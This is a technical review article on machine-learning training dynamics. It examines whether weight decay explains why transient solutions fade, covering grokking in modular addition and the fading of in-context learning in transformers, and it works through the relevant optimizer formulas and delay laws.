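# Removing weight decay to test whether norm pressure makes neural network solutions fade

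## Transient solutions, weight decay and the norm explanation

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, and they can solve the task in different ways, such as storing the answers or working them out by a rule. The part of the weights that carries out one particular solution is a *circuit*. In a long training run, a network sometimes learns one solution and later loses it to another, even though the first already gave right answers. The lost solution is called a *transient solution*.

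It is not obvious why training would remove a circuit that works. One explanation is based on weight decay, a common part of training that pulls every weight towards zero. If two circuits do the same job, weight decay penalizes the one with larger weights more, so the one with smaller weights gradually replaces it. Removing weight decay should show whether this explanation is right, but researchers have tried it in several settings with conflicting results.

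### Two cases that run in opposite directions

One case comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence and can look back at earlier items when it produces an answer. It can answer from examples in the input with no change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning* (ICL), or from associations that training has stored in the weights, which is called *in-weights learning* (IWL). Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 million steps on sequences that either strategy could solve. The networks first answered from context, but that ability then faded and accuracy from stored associations slowly rose, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before ICL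 peaked, so ICL had looked permanent.

The other case is *grokking*, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. The network memorises first and finds the general rule afterwards. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In the paper's best-known run, on division modulo 97 without weight decay, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the held-out part of the table took nearly a million to do so.

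So the general solution fades in the transformer case and the memorised one fades in grokking. ICL is general in that it works on items the network has never seen, provided the input contains a labelled example. Singh and colleagues described its disappearance as in a sense the opposite of grokking. Together, the two cases rule out the two simplest explanations, that long training favours general rules or that it favours memorisation. Explaining both cases requires some other quantity that favours the surviving solution each time. The size of the weights could be that quantity, since a general circuit might need smaller weights than a memorising one in one network and larger weights in another.

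"Loses" here describes the network's behaviour, and the weights can keep traces of what no longer shows in it. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) gives an example from a simpler version of the transformer case, where each input sequence contains points from a hidden linear rule and training draws the rules from a fixed set. When the set is small, the network first gets better on rules outside it and then overfits to those inside. Removing the memorised information from the trained weights closed roughly half the gap between the trained network's performance and the best performance that early stopping would have kept.

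### Items, labels and the test sequences

The transformer experiments need a way to tell ICL from IWL, because a network that gets every training sequence right could be using either. The standard method goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The items are images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, which has 1,623 character classes with 20 drawings of each. Every class keeps one numerical label throughout training. The network sees several item-label pairs (the context) and then an unlabelled item (the query), whose label it must produce.

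The smallest version has two pairs and a query. Suppose that class X always carries the label 23 and class Y the label 24. A training sequence then reads: X 23, Y 24, X ?. The answer is 23, and there are two ways to get it. The network can find the other X in the context and copy the label beside it, or it can ignore the context and recall that X goes with 23. Test sequences break this agreement by changing the context:

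| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer by copying from the matching item | Answer from stored associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 23, which the context does not offer |
| IWL test | Z 25, Y 24 | X | no match to copy | 23 |
| CIWL test | Z 23, Y 24 | X | no match to copy | 23, which the context does offer |
| Flip test | X 24, Y 23 | X | 24 | 23 |

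The ICL test reassigns the labels, so stored associations are useless and the model must rely on the context. Scoring considers only the two labels in the context, so guessing is right half the time. The IWL test removes the query's class from the context. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, the right label in this test could be any of about 1,600, so guessing almost never succeeded. Their contexts were longer, with eight pairs, and in the "bursty" training sequences the query's class appeared in three of them, which encourages ICL.

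Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, added the tests in the last two rows to their analysis of a two-layer transformer. One tests for a hybrid strategy they named *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL), and its results changed the explanation of what replaces ICL. At the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test and barely above chance on the IWL test. It had stored which label belongs to X but could use that knowledge only when that label, 23, appeared somewhere in the input, whichever item it was paired with. The flip test measures which strategy dominates, from 0 for pure CIWL to 1 for pure ICL. The two coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, with the balance shifting towards CIWL.

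They also found that the two strategies use some of the same circuitry. The second layer, which copies a label to the output, hardly changed during the switch. The change was in the first layer, where the attention heads (the components that select which earlier positions to read from) switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. This overlap is awkward for a norm explanation because, if two circuits have half their weights in common, there is no clean way to say how much of the network's total weight belongs to each.

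### Modular addition

Most grokking experiments use modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P. With P = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. The full addition table has P × P entries. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest, a set-up that Power and colleagues compared to filling in a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 37 comes after 36. It can fit the training entries by memorizing them one by one, but it can only work out the test entries if it learns the structure of the table.

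Later work has most often copied the version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for P = 113, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after around 10,000 passes through the data. They then analyzed the trained network's internals to find the rule it had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and picks the label that matches the resulting angle. It does this at a few frequencies (five in the main model) and adds up the results so that only the right label gets a large total.

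Because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could track its growth. The rotation circuit formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, in a phase they call cleanup, when the memorising components disappeared. The memorised solution therefore coexisted for a while with the completed rotation circuit, much as ICL and CIWL overlap in the transformer case. They attribute the cleanup to weight decay.

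### Weight norm, L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay

θ is the list of all the network's weights. The *weight norm* ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. We can compute the norm for the whole network or for a named part.

There are two ways to keep the norm down. An *L2 penalty* adds a term to the loss, usually (λ/2)‖θ‖², where the coefficient λ sets its strength. Its gradient is λθ, so the penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size. *Decoupled weight decay* leaves the loss alone and shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, outside the gradient update. Many papers call both of them "weight decay", and for plain gradient descent that does no harm. With g for the gradient of the unpenalised loss and α for the learning rate, the step with an L2 penalty is

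θ ← θ − α(g + λθ) = (1 − αλ)θ − αg

which is the ordinary step plus a shrinkage by the fraction αλ.

Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, breaks the equivalence. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with habitually large gradients do not take larger steps. If we leave out a correction that matters only early in training, Adam with an L2 penalty computes

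h = g + λθ

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)h

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)h²

θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε)

where β₁ and β₂ set the length of the averages and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, keeps the decay out of both averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε) − αλθ

In the L2 version, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the loss gradient. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 0.1 and the other 0.001, the penalty pulls the second toward zero 100 times as strongly as the first, provided its own gradient is small compared with these. AdamW's decay shrinks both weights by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimizers that rescale gradients in this way, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay.

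The formulas also matter for transient solutions, which fade after the network has fitted its data and the gradients of the loss have become small. As g approaches zero, m is close to λθ and √v is close to λ|θ|, so λ cancels. Adam with an L2 penalty then moves each weight towards zero by about α per step, whatever the value of λ, until the loss gradient grows large enough to oppose the movement. AdamW still shrinks each weight by αλθ per step, in proportion to λ.

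AdamW and Adam with an L2 penalty also settle at different weight norms. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) calculated the norm at which growth from noisy gradient steps balances shrinkage from decay, for weights whose overall scale does not affect the output. Under AdamW, a group of C weights settles at a norm of about √(αC/2λ). Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the norm follows a cube root and also depends on the size of the gradients. Doubling the coefficient λ lowers the settled norm by a factor of 1.41 under AdamW and, for gradients of the same scale, 1.26 under Adam with an L2 penalty.

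Even for AdamW alone, a weight decay coefficient is ambiguous unless the convention is stated. In the original paper, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction λ, scaled by a schedule factor. Optax, an optimizer library, also multiplies λ by the learning rate, as PyTorch and other frameworks do, according to its documentation. The coefficient of 1 in the modular addition experiment makes sense only under the library convention, where it removes 0.1% of each weight per step. Under the original convention, it would erase the weights at every step. With no gradient to oppose it, decay of 0.1% per step halves a weight in about 700 steps. At the same learning rate, halving takes about 69,000 steps with the default of 0.01 in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, and about 7 million with the Optax default of 0.0001. In PyTorch's *Adam*, the option labelled "weight_decay" is an L2 penalty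 unless the user sets a separate switch.

The two main cases apply weight decay differently. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW in their grokking experiments. In their 2023 experiments on ICL, Singh and colleagues used Adam and added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0003 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step count. The weight decay coefficients from the two sets of experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

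### The norm-pressure account

A model with three weights shows how a pull towards small weights can replace one solution with another. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ on a single example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example perfectly. Only (1, 1, 1) adds any three numbers correctly, and it also has the smallest norm of all the solutions that fit, about 1.73.

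When plain gradient descent starts at (2, 0, −2), each step raises all three weights equally because the loss depends only on their sum. Training stops at (3, 1, −1), which has norm 3.32. This solution fits the training example but is wrong on almost all other inputs. For example, it gives 2 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. With a little weight decay, the differences between the weights, which the loss does not affect, shrink by the fraction αλ at every step, and the weights move along the set of perfect fits until they are close to (1, 1, 1).

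*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that something similar happens for a broad class of losses. When the weight decay coefficient λ is small, training first follows the path it would have taken without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins a slow drift that lowers the norm while staying within the set of solutions it has reached. The theorem covers an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent, whereas the transformer experiments use Adam or AdamW, for which the drift may take a different route.

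According to the norm-pressure account, when two circuits fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one with the smaller weight norm. A solution is therefore transient when training finds it quickly but another circuit, which takes longer to learn, fits the data equally well with a smaller norm.

Varma, Shah and colleagues gave the account its present form in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They define a circuit's efficiency as how large an output it produces for a given norm. The account remains a standard explanation of grokking. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, presents it along with its correct predictions.

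The norm explanation is harder to apply to ICL, for two reasons. The first is that ICL may be the solution with the smaller norm. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved for one family of networks that the smallest weight norm able to compute a function matches the length of the shortest program for it, up to a logarithmic factor. A list of 1,600 item-label associations makes a longer program than "find the matching item and copy its label", so on that reasoning weight decay should protect ICL. The theorem holds in the limit of long programs and for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, so it does not settle which circuit has the smaller norm in a small transformer. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that ICL has the larger one.

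The other assumption is that both solutions fit the training data equally well. In the ICL experiments, the training loss kept falling as ICL faded, which suggests that the replacement fits slightly better. Singh and colleagues offered a possible reason. Attention always puts a little weight on items that do not match, so copying from context is never quite exact, and the network can keep lowering its loss by relying on it less. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the general solution to the linear-rule version of the task as a by-product of underfitting. In its account, the memorising solution minimises the training loss, and a partly trained network implements a simplified version of it that happens to resemble the general rule. If either explanation is complete, ICL would fade without any pressure on the norm.

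The removal test sets weight decay to zero, changes nothing else in the training recipe, and checks whether the first solution survives.

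## What a norm explanation predicts when weight decay is removed

Whether a removal test counts for or against the norm-pressure account depends on what the account predicts at zero weight decay. Different versions make different predictions for that case, and some make none.

### Competition between circuits

Varma and colleagues work with networks that choose among a fixed set of answers. The network gives each answer a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers

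total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where the cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the training examples, and p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

Cross-entropy can still fall after the network gets every training example right. Multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 makes it more confident in its right answers, which lowers the cross-entropy. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. Training settles where a further gain in confidence would increase the penalty as much as it reduces the cross-entropy.

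When two circuits both give right answers, their logits add up, and the network can get the same total from either. The total loss is lowest when most of the output comes from the more efficient circuit, the one that needs less norm to produce it. Efficiency is hard to express as a single ratio of output to norm, because output does not grow in proportion to weight size. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore compare circuits at the same average logit and count the one with the smaller norm as more efficient.

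Suppose two circuits produce the same output, one with a squared norm of 40 and the other with a squared norm of 10. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.20 for the larger circuit and 0.05 for the smaller, a difference of 0.15 in total loss. With that difference, the smaller circuit would match the larger one's total loss even if it gave the right answer a probability of only about 86% on each training example and the larger one gave it 100%. At λ = 0 both penalties are zero, so the norm penalty no longer favors the smaller circuit.

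For AdamW, whose decay is not part of the loss, the clearest prediction is how long the norm takes to shrink. With a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would halve the norm, taking the squared norm from 40 to 10, in about 693 steps at λ = 1, about 6,930 steps at λ = 0.1, and never at λ = 0.

### A jump at zero

The less efficient circuit need not disappear completely. Let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths at which the network uses two circuits, and let P₁ and P₂ be their norms at strength 1. In a κ-layer network, running a circuit at strength w takes a norm of w^(1/κ)P, so the total loss is

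cross-entropy(w₁ + w₂) + (λ/2)[(w₁^(1/κ)P₁)² + (w₂^(1/κ)P₂)²]

Varma and colleagues prove that the best split between the circuits depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit remains. If κ is below 2, both remain, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In their simulation, κ is 1.2 and the norms P are 1 and 2, so the exponent is −3 and the efficient circuit should be eight times as strong as the other.

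That ratio does not depend on λ, so weak and strong decay lead to the same eight-to-one split, although the total output differs. When λ is exactly zero, the bracket drops out and the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so all splits with the same sum have the same loss. The predicted end state therefore changes abruptly at λ = 0. Lowering λ, even by a factor of a thousand, tests how fast the weights reach the eight-to-one split, but it doesn't test what happens without decay.

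Efficiency explains which circuit a network ends up using, but not why the other one appears first. Varma and colleagues name three ingredients for grokking: a generalising circuit exists alongside a memorising one, it is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. They tested these ingredients in a simulation where both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training could change only their strengths. The memorising table took over first. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then replaced it. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, it never grew. When they let both tables grow equally fast, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not whether real networks have them, because the researchers built the circuits in by hand.

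Varma and colleagues expect a general rule to become more efficient than memorisation as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a rule that already covers the example needs no change. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, memorisation is more efficient, and a network that has already learned the rule should lose it again. They call this *ungrokking*. The general solution is the transient one, as in the fading of ICL.

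They tested this on modular addition by training networks on the full table and then training them further on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero. The theory also predicts that the strength of decay should not affect the size at which this happens, since it does not affect which circuit is more efficient, and the curves for different strengths nearly coincided. I consider this the best evidence for the account, because few rival explanations would predict it. However, the theory makes this prediction only when some decay is present.

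### What the account requires

For norm pressure to explain why a solution fades, four things must hold:

- Both solutions fit the training data equally well.
- The replacement has a smaller norm at equal output.
- Something in training penalises the norm.
- The network can get from one solution to the other.

A small difference in fit can reverse the prediction. Suppose the original solution has a squared norm of 10 and its replacement has 40, but the replacement's cross-entropy is lower by 0.01. The replacement has the lower total loss only if (λ/2) × 30 is less than 0.01, or λ is below about 0.0007. If λ is larger, the penalty keeps the original solution from fading. Removing decay would then make the original fade because it fits slightly worse, whereas the norm-pressure account predicts that removing decay prevents fading.

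This may be the case with ICL, whose replacement seems to fit slightly better. Varma and colleagues suggest in passing that weight decay should favour ICL when the dataset is large enough, but norm pressure can explain the fading only if decay favours the replacement. The two views use the same theory but predict opposite results from removing decay. Choosing between them in advance requires separately measuring which circuit has the smaller norm.

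Varma and colleagues made this measurement in modular addition. They got networks that only memorise by training on random labels, which leave no rule to find. They got networks that only apply the rule by training on large parts of the table and keeping the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation method. As the training set grew, only the memorising networks needed more norm to produce the same logits. The random starting weights also made a large difference to how much norm a network needed, and some memorising networks needed less than the rule-based ones.

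The norm of the whole network is a poor substitute for the norms of the individual circuits, because a fall in it shows that decay is working but not which circuit is shrinking. In one run that Varma and colleagues followed closely, the outputs of both circuits rose for more than a thousand steps while the total norm fell, possibly because decay was removing weights that neither circuit used.

Removing weight decay directly changes only one requirement of the norm explanation, that something penalises the norm. It may not remove the whole penalty, because plain gradient descent has an implicit bias that can favour small-norm solutions even at λ = 0.

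### Three claims about decay

People who attribute fading to weight decay may mean that fading requires it, that it contributes to fading, or that it only affects how fast fading happens. Removing weight decay tests each of these claims differently.

| Claim | Prediction at zero decay | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay is necessary for the fading | The first solution survives for good | The first solution fades |
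| Decay contributes to the fading | The first solution fades less completely, or in fewer runs | It fades just as far, or further |
| Decay only sets the speed | The first solution fades just as far, but later | It fades no later, or stops short however long training lasts |

If the first solution fades at the same time and to the same extent with and without decay, all three claims are false. They are also false if it fades sooner without decay, in which case decay was probably preserving it. If the solution survives without decay, the result is harder to interpret, because a solution still present when the run ends may just be fading slowly.

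Showing that weight decay is unnecessary would not rule out norm pressure, because an implicit bias could supply the pressure instead. Varma and colleagues take roughly this position. They acknowledge that grokking happens without weight decay and that their explanation is therefore incomplete. They speculate that some other effect also favours the general circuit, and that the speed of the change depends on the sum of that effect and decay. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the norm explanation harder to test. Unless its defenders show separately that the other effect works through the norm, "norm pressure" just means whatever makes the first solution fade.

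### Drifting among solutions that already fit

Comparing total losses shows which solution the training objective favors, but not whether the network can reach it. Several theorems address this by following the weights after the training loss has reached zero. They treat training as a continuous process in which one unit of time corresponds to 1/α steps at learning rate α.

*The Geometry of Grokking* explains why decay takes over at this stage. The weight settings that fit the data perfectly form a connected surface, at least locally. Close to this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it: the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the surface is at most a constant times the distance from the surface. The loss therefore keeps the network near the surface, while decay moves it along the surface in the direction that lowers the norm fastest.

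The paper also trains a two-weight version of the addition model from the previous section, on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights reach (0, 2) within about ten steps and take a few hundred more to drift to (1, 1). With a smaller λ, they stay closer to the line of perfect fits and take longer to reach (1, 1). At λ = 0 they would stay at (0, 2), so in this setting the drift to (1, 1) requires weight decay.

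The proof in *The Geometry of Grokking* assumes squared error, continuous training and a decay coefficient λ close to zero. Boursier and colleagues describe the difference between a little decay and none in terms of the order of two limits. Training forever at each positive λ and then shrinking λ towards zero leads to a solution of lower norm, while setting λ to zero first and then training forever leads to the solution that the loss alone would have found. In their account, grokking occurs when these two solutions differ.

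One of their experiments shows the two timescales. A network trained with λ = 0.001 had to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers with a simple hidden structure, given half of its entries. It fitted the known entries almost at once but got the missing ones wrong. Its norm began to fall around time 1/λ = 1,000, and by time 10,000 the network had recovered the full table.

The proof by Boursier and colleagues has limited relevance to removal tests on transformers because it assumes that the weights settle at finite values without decay. With cross-entropy and perfectly fitted data, the weights keep growing because larger logits always lower the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of training Varma and colleagues used in their experiments. Boursier and colleagues also note that grokking occurs without decay in classification, where the optimizer's implicit bias can produce it, but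 they know of no case in regression, where the network predicts a number. A norm theorist can therefore hold that grokking requires decay with squared error, while decay only helps with cross-entropy.

The drift also may not reach the solution with the smallest norm. It approaches points where no small move among the perfect fits lowers the norm. A solution can therefore survive under decay even when a lower-norm solution exists elsewhere. Musat's link between small norm and short programs concerns the smallest possible norm, so it does not predict the outcome of an actual training run.

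### Large starting weights and the wrong kind of simplicity

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) covers classification with homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Rescaling the weights of such a network does not change its predicted class, because all the logits scale together and the largest stays the largest. The size of the weights therefore cannot explain by itself why the network's predictions change. The explanation has to involve how training changes the direction of the weights as they shrink.

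In this theory the network starts with weights s times their normal size, where s is large, and with its output set to zero. Large weights magnify small changes, so the network can fit the training data with hardly any change of direction. It behaves like a model with fixed features that learns only how to combine them. Decay meanwhile shrinks the weights, whose size after time t is about s·e^(−λt). When this falls to normal size, small changes of direction no longer suffice and the network has to learn new features. Setting s·e^(−λt) equal to 1 gives the time of the change:

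t ≈ (1/λ) log s

Lyu and colleagues prove that the change is sharp for large s. The network still behaves like the fixed-feature model shortly before this time, and shortly afterward it reaches a solution that meets the basic mathematical conditions for having the smallest norm at a given fit. They tested this on a multiplication table with 5% of the entries known, using s = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, for which the formula gives about 230,000 steps. The training loss was low after about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. That is roughly four times the estimate, which is reasonably close for a formula that holds only in the limit of very large s.

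The same norm pressure can remove a general solution as well as a memorised one, depending on the task. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the fixed-feature model but not the solution that weight decay favours. The network reached 100% test accuracy, kept it for a while, and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this "misgrokking".

Whether a small norm helps also depends on what it means for the network. In this experiment, each effective weight on an input was the difference between two squares, u² − v². Penalising the squares of u and v therefore penalises the absolute size of the effective weight, which favours using few inputs. This helps if the true rule uses only three of 100,000 inputs, as in one of the grokking experiments, and hurts if the rule uses all of them.

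*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case for a regression problem, using a family of norms that all lead to a perfect fit of the training data. As one parameter of the norm passes a threshold, the error on the underlying rule jumps from zero to the error of a model that always outputs zero. We therefore cannot infer from a description such as "copy from context" or "recall the label" which solution decay will favour in a given transformer.

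In the setting that Lyu and colleagues studied most closely, a two-layer network for modular addition eventually generalised perfectly without weight decay, but it did so gradually. This fits the claim that decay sets the speed, and perhaps the sharpness, of a change to generalisation that would happen anyway.

### The norm-separation delay law

If decay drives the fading, its strength should determine how long the fading takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula. Once the network has fitted its data, the loss gradient is close to zero, and a training step reduces to

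θ ← (1 − αλ)θ

Each step multiplies the squared norm V by (1 − αλ)², which is about 1 − 2αλ. After n steps V has fallen from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to about V_mem·e^(−2αλn). If the network generalises when V reaches the level of the general solution, V_post, the delay is

n ≈ (1/(2αλ)) log(V_mem/V_post)

For squared norms of 40 and 10 at α = 0.001 and λ = 1, this gives the 693 steps of the earlier example. Truong and colleagues state the law up to a constant factor, without the 2. In their main modular addition setting, V was about 3,900 at memorisation and about 300 after grokking. For these values, the formula above gives about 1,280 steps, and the delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten runs.

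The derivation assumes that the optimizer first reaches a memorised solution with a large norm, which very strong decay can prevent. It also assumes that, near that solution, the output depends almost linearly on the weights and the noise in the gradients is limited. Finally, the learning rate must be no larger than λ/L, where L measures how sharply the loss curves. No positive learning rate meets this condition at λ = 0, so the theorem does not apply there, although its formula gives an infinite delay. Truong and colleagues accept that grokking without decay may need a separate explanation.

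They also argue that a delay is impossible unless the memorised solution has the larger norm. Their proof relies on the norm only falling after memorisation, so it rules out only a delay produced by this mechanism. In support, they report 15 runs on a different task, sparse parity, where the norm rose after memorisation and the networks generalised without delay.

The step from a shrinking norm to a changed solution is the weakest part of the derivation. If all the weights shrank by the same fraction, they would soon stop fitting the data. In the three-weight model from the previous section, the weights (3, 1, −1) must keep adding up to 3, so decay can shrink only the differences between them. Their squared norm follows 3 + 8e^(−2αλn), which approaches 3 but never reaches it. With V_mem = 11 and V_post = 3, the delay law predicts generalisation when the weights are about (2.04, 1, −0.04).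 For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, these weights give 3.9 instead of the correct 6. The true delay depends on how close the weights must come to (1, 1, 1) before we count the answers as right. This changes the logarithm in the formula but not the dependence on 1/λ.

A follow-up, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), adds a condition on direction. The norm has to fall far enough, and the weights also have to turn far enough from their direction at memorisation, by about 48 degrees in the main case. This fits the point about homogeneous networks, where shrinking the weights without turning them leaves the answers unchanged.

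The follow-up also drops the assumption that the gradient step becomes negligible. Because AdamW rescales the gradient, the step can remain large when the gradient is tiny. In one-layer transformers, the squared norm shrank at about 0.24 times the rate of 2αλ that the simple derivation gives. Truong and colleagues' earlier paper reported a rate of 1.41αλ, about three times as fast. Part of the difference probably comes from the fitting. The earlier paper allowed the norm to level off above zero, while the follow-up fitted a straight line to its logarithm, which makes the decay look slower when the norm does level off. I trust the 1/λ form of the law more than any of its constants.

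### How long a run without decay must last

A delay proportional to 1/λ makes survival at zero decay hard to establish, since a solution that fades slowly looks permanent in a short run. If decay and some other pressure add up, as Varma and colleagues suggest, we can estimate how long to wait. Let T be the number of steps until the first solution fades. The speed of fading is then

1/T = a + bλ

where b is the effect of decay and a is the effect of everything else. If decay is necessary, a is zero.

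Suppose a solution fades after 10,000 steps at λ = 1 and after 50,000 steps at λ = 0.1. If decay were the only pressure, fading at λ = 0.1 would take 100,000 steps. If the fading rate, defined as one divided by the number of steps, is a + bλ, then a = 0.000011 and b = 0.000089, so the solution should fade after about 90,000 steps without decay. An experimenter who stopped that run at 50,000 steps, which was long enough at λ = 0.1, would find the solution intact and wrongly conclude that decay was necessary.

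The estimate is rough because the strength of decay also affects the delay by changing how large the weights are when the network first fits its data. Using several positive values of λ instead of two gives a better line and makes it possible to check whether the points lie on one. If they don't, the only reliable test is to train with zero decay for many times longer than the slowest fading seen with decay.

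## Whole-network removal in in-context learning experiments

When a solution survives in a run without weight decay, the run may have been too short to show it fading. This problem doesn't arise for in-context learning (ICL), which fades even in networks trained without weight decay. A moderate penalty on the weights makes ICL last longer, the opposite of what we would expect if weight decay caused the fading.

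### The 2023 penalty sweep

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and a width of 64, so each layer represented an item by 64 numbers. A small image network, trained alongside the transformer, converted the drawings into this form. The standard data had 1,600 character classes. Each step used 32 sequences, so 50 million steps came to 1.6 billion sequences. The researchers ran every experiment with two random seeds and saw no qualitative difference between them.

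There are more than 10²⁷ possible training sequences, so the network almost never sees the same one twice. Stored associations also give the right answer on new sequences like those in training, so IWL is not overfitting, unlike the memorised solution in grokking.

The paper's main results come from networks trained with its standard recipe, which had no weight decay. ICL faded in both deeper and shallower networks, and depth had no clear effect. It also faded on eight datasets that replaced the drawings with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models. Raising the number of classes from 1,600 to 12,800 slowed the fading but did not stop it. These results rule out the claim that fading requires weight decay.

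Decay might still contribute to the fading or speed it up, and testing that requires a comparison with penalised networks. Singh and colleagues made this comparison because they reasoned that if a penalty favours the general solution in grokking, it might also protect ICL, the more general solution here. They added the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. The penalty covered the whole network except the parameters of batch normalisation, which keeps signals at a standard scale.

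Without the penalty, ICL rose and then fell as before. As the coefficient increased, the decline became shallower until ICL stayed level to the end of training. Above a coefficient of 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL accuracy never rose above zero.

The results with moderate penalties contradict both claims, at least for this network and task, because ICL faded further and faster without the penalty than with it. ICL may still have been fading in the penalised networks, too slowly to see, but that would mean the penalty slowed the fading. If norm pressure caused the fading, the penalty should have sped it up.

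At some strengths, the penalty did make one solution fade, with IWL accuracy rising slightly and then falling back. The norm-pressure account predicts this fading if stored associations need larger weights than copying from context does. Its predicted direction was therefore right for IWL, although the effect was small, and wrong for ICL.

Copying the coefficient into AdamW would not reproduce the experiment, because an L2 penalty under Adam is not equivalent to decoupled decay. Library versions of AdamW multiply the coefficient by the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates that Singh and colleagues used add up to about 266 over 50 million steps. A coefficient of 0.0001 would therefore shrink the weights by less than 3% over the whole run. With so little decay, ICL would probably fade.

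### Why a very strong penalty also removes ICL

The return of fading above 0.0001 is poor evidence for norm pressure, even though more decay led to more fading. Norm pressure replaces one working solution with another, and no replacement appeared. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength of the penalty also does not affect which of two circuits is more efficient, so if a moderate penalty favours ICL over IWL, a stronger one should too.

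A stronger penalty, however, can outweigh the benefit of every solution. A network that gives all 1,600 labels the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 1,600, or about 7.4. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so no circuit can improve on this by more than 7.4. At a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a squared norm of 7,400 adds 7.4 to the loss, which cancels even the largest possible improvement. The 12-layer transformer has about 893,000 weights, according to Singh's code guide, *In context learning dynamics in transformers*, so its squared norm reaches 7,400 when a typical weight is only about 0.09.

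If ICL has a smaller norm than its replacement but fits slightly worse, that would explain the results at both ends of the sweep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICL has a squared norm of 20,000, and that its replacement has a squared norm of 21,000 but a cross-entropy lower by 0.01. Once the coefficient exceeds 0.00001, the replacement's extra penalty outweighs its better fit. Above about 0.00037, the penalty on the ICL circuit exceeds any reduction in cross-entropy the circuit could provide. ICL would therefore last at coefficients between these two values and disappear on either side.

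The training curves are consistent with damage to the network but do not prove it. With a penalty, the total loss levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall, but that total includes the penalty itself. The IWL test also cannot detect CIWL, so an over-penalised network could in principle have switched to CIWL unnoticed. This is unlikely, and damage is the better explanation, because CIWL also has to store an association for every class, and weaker penalties already suppressed stored associations.

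### Which solution has the smaller norm

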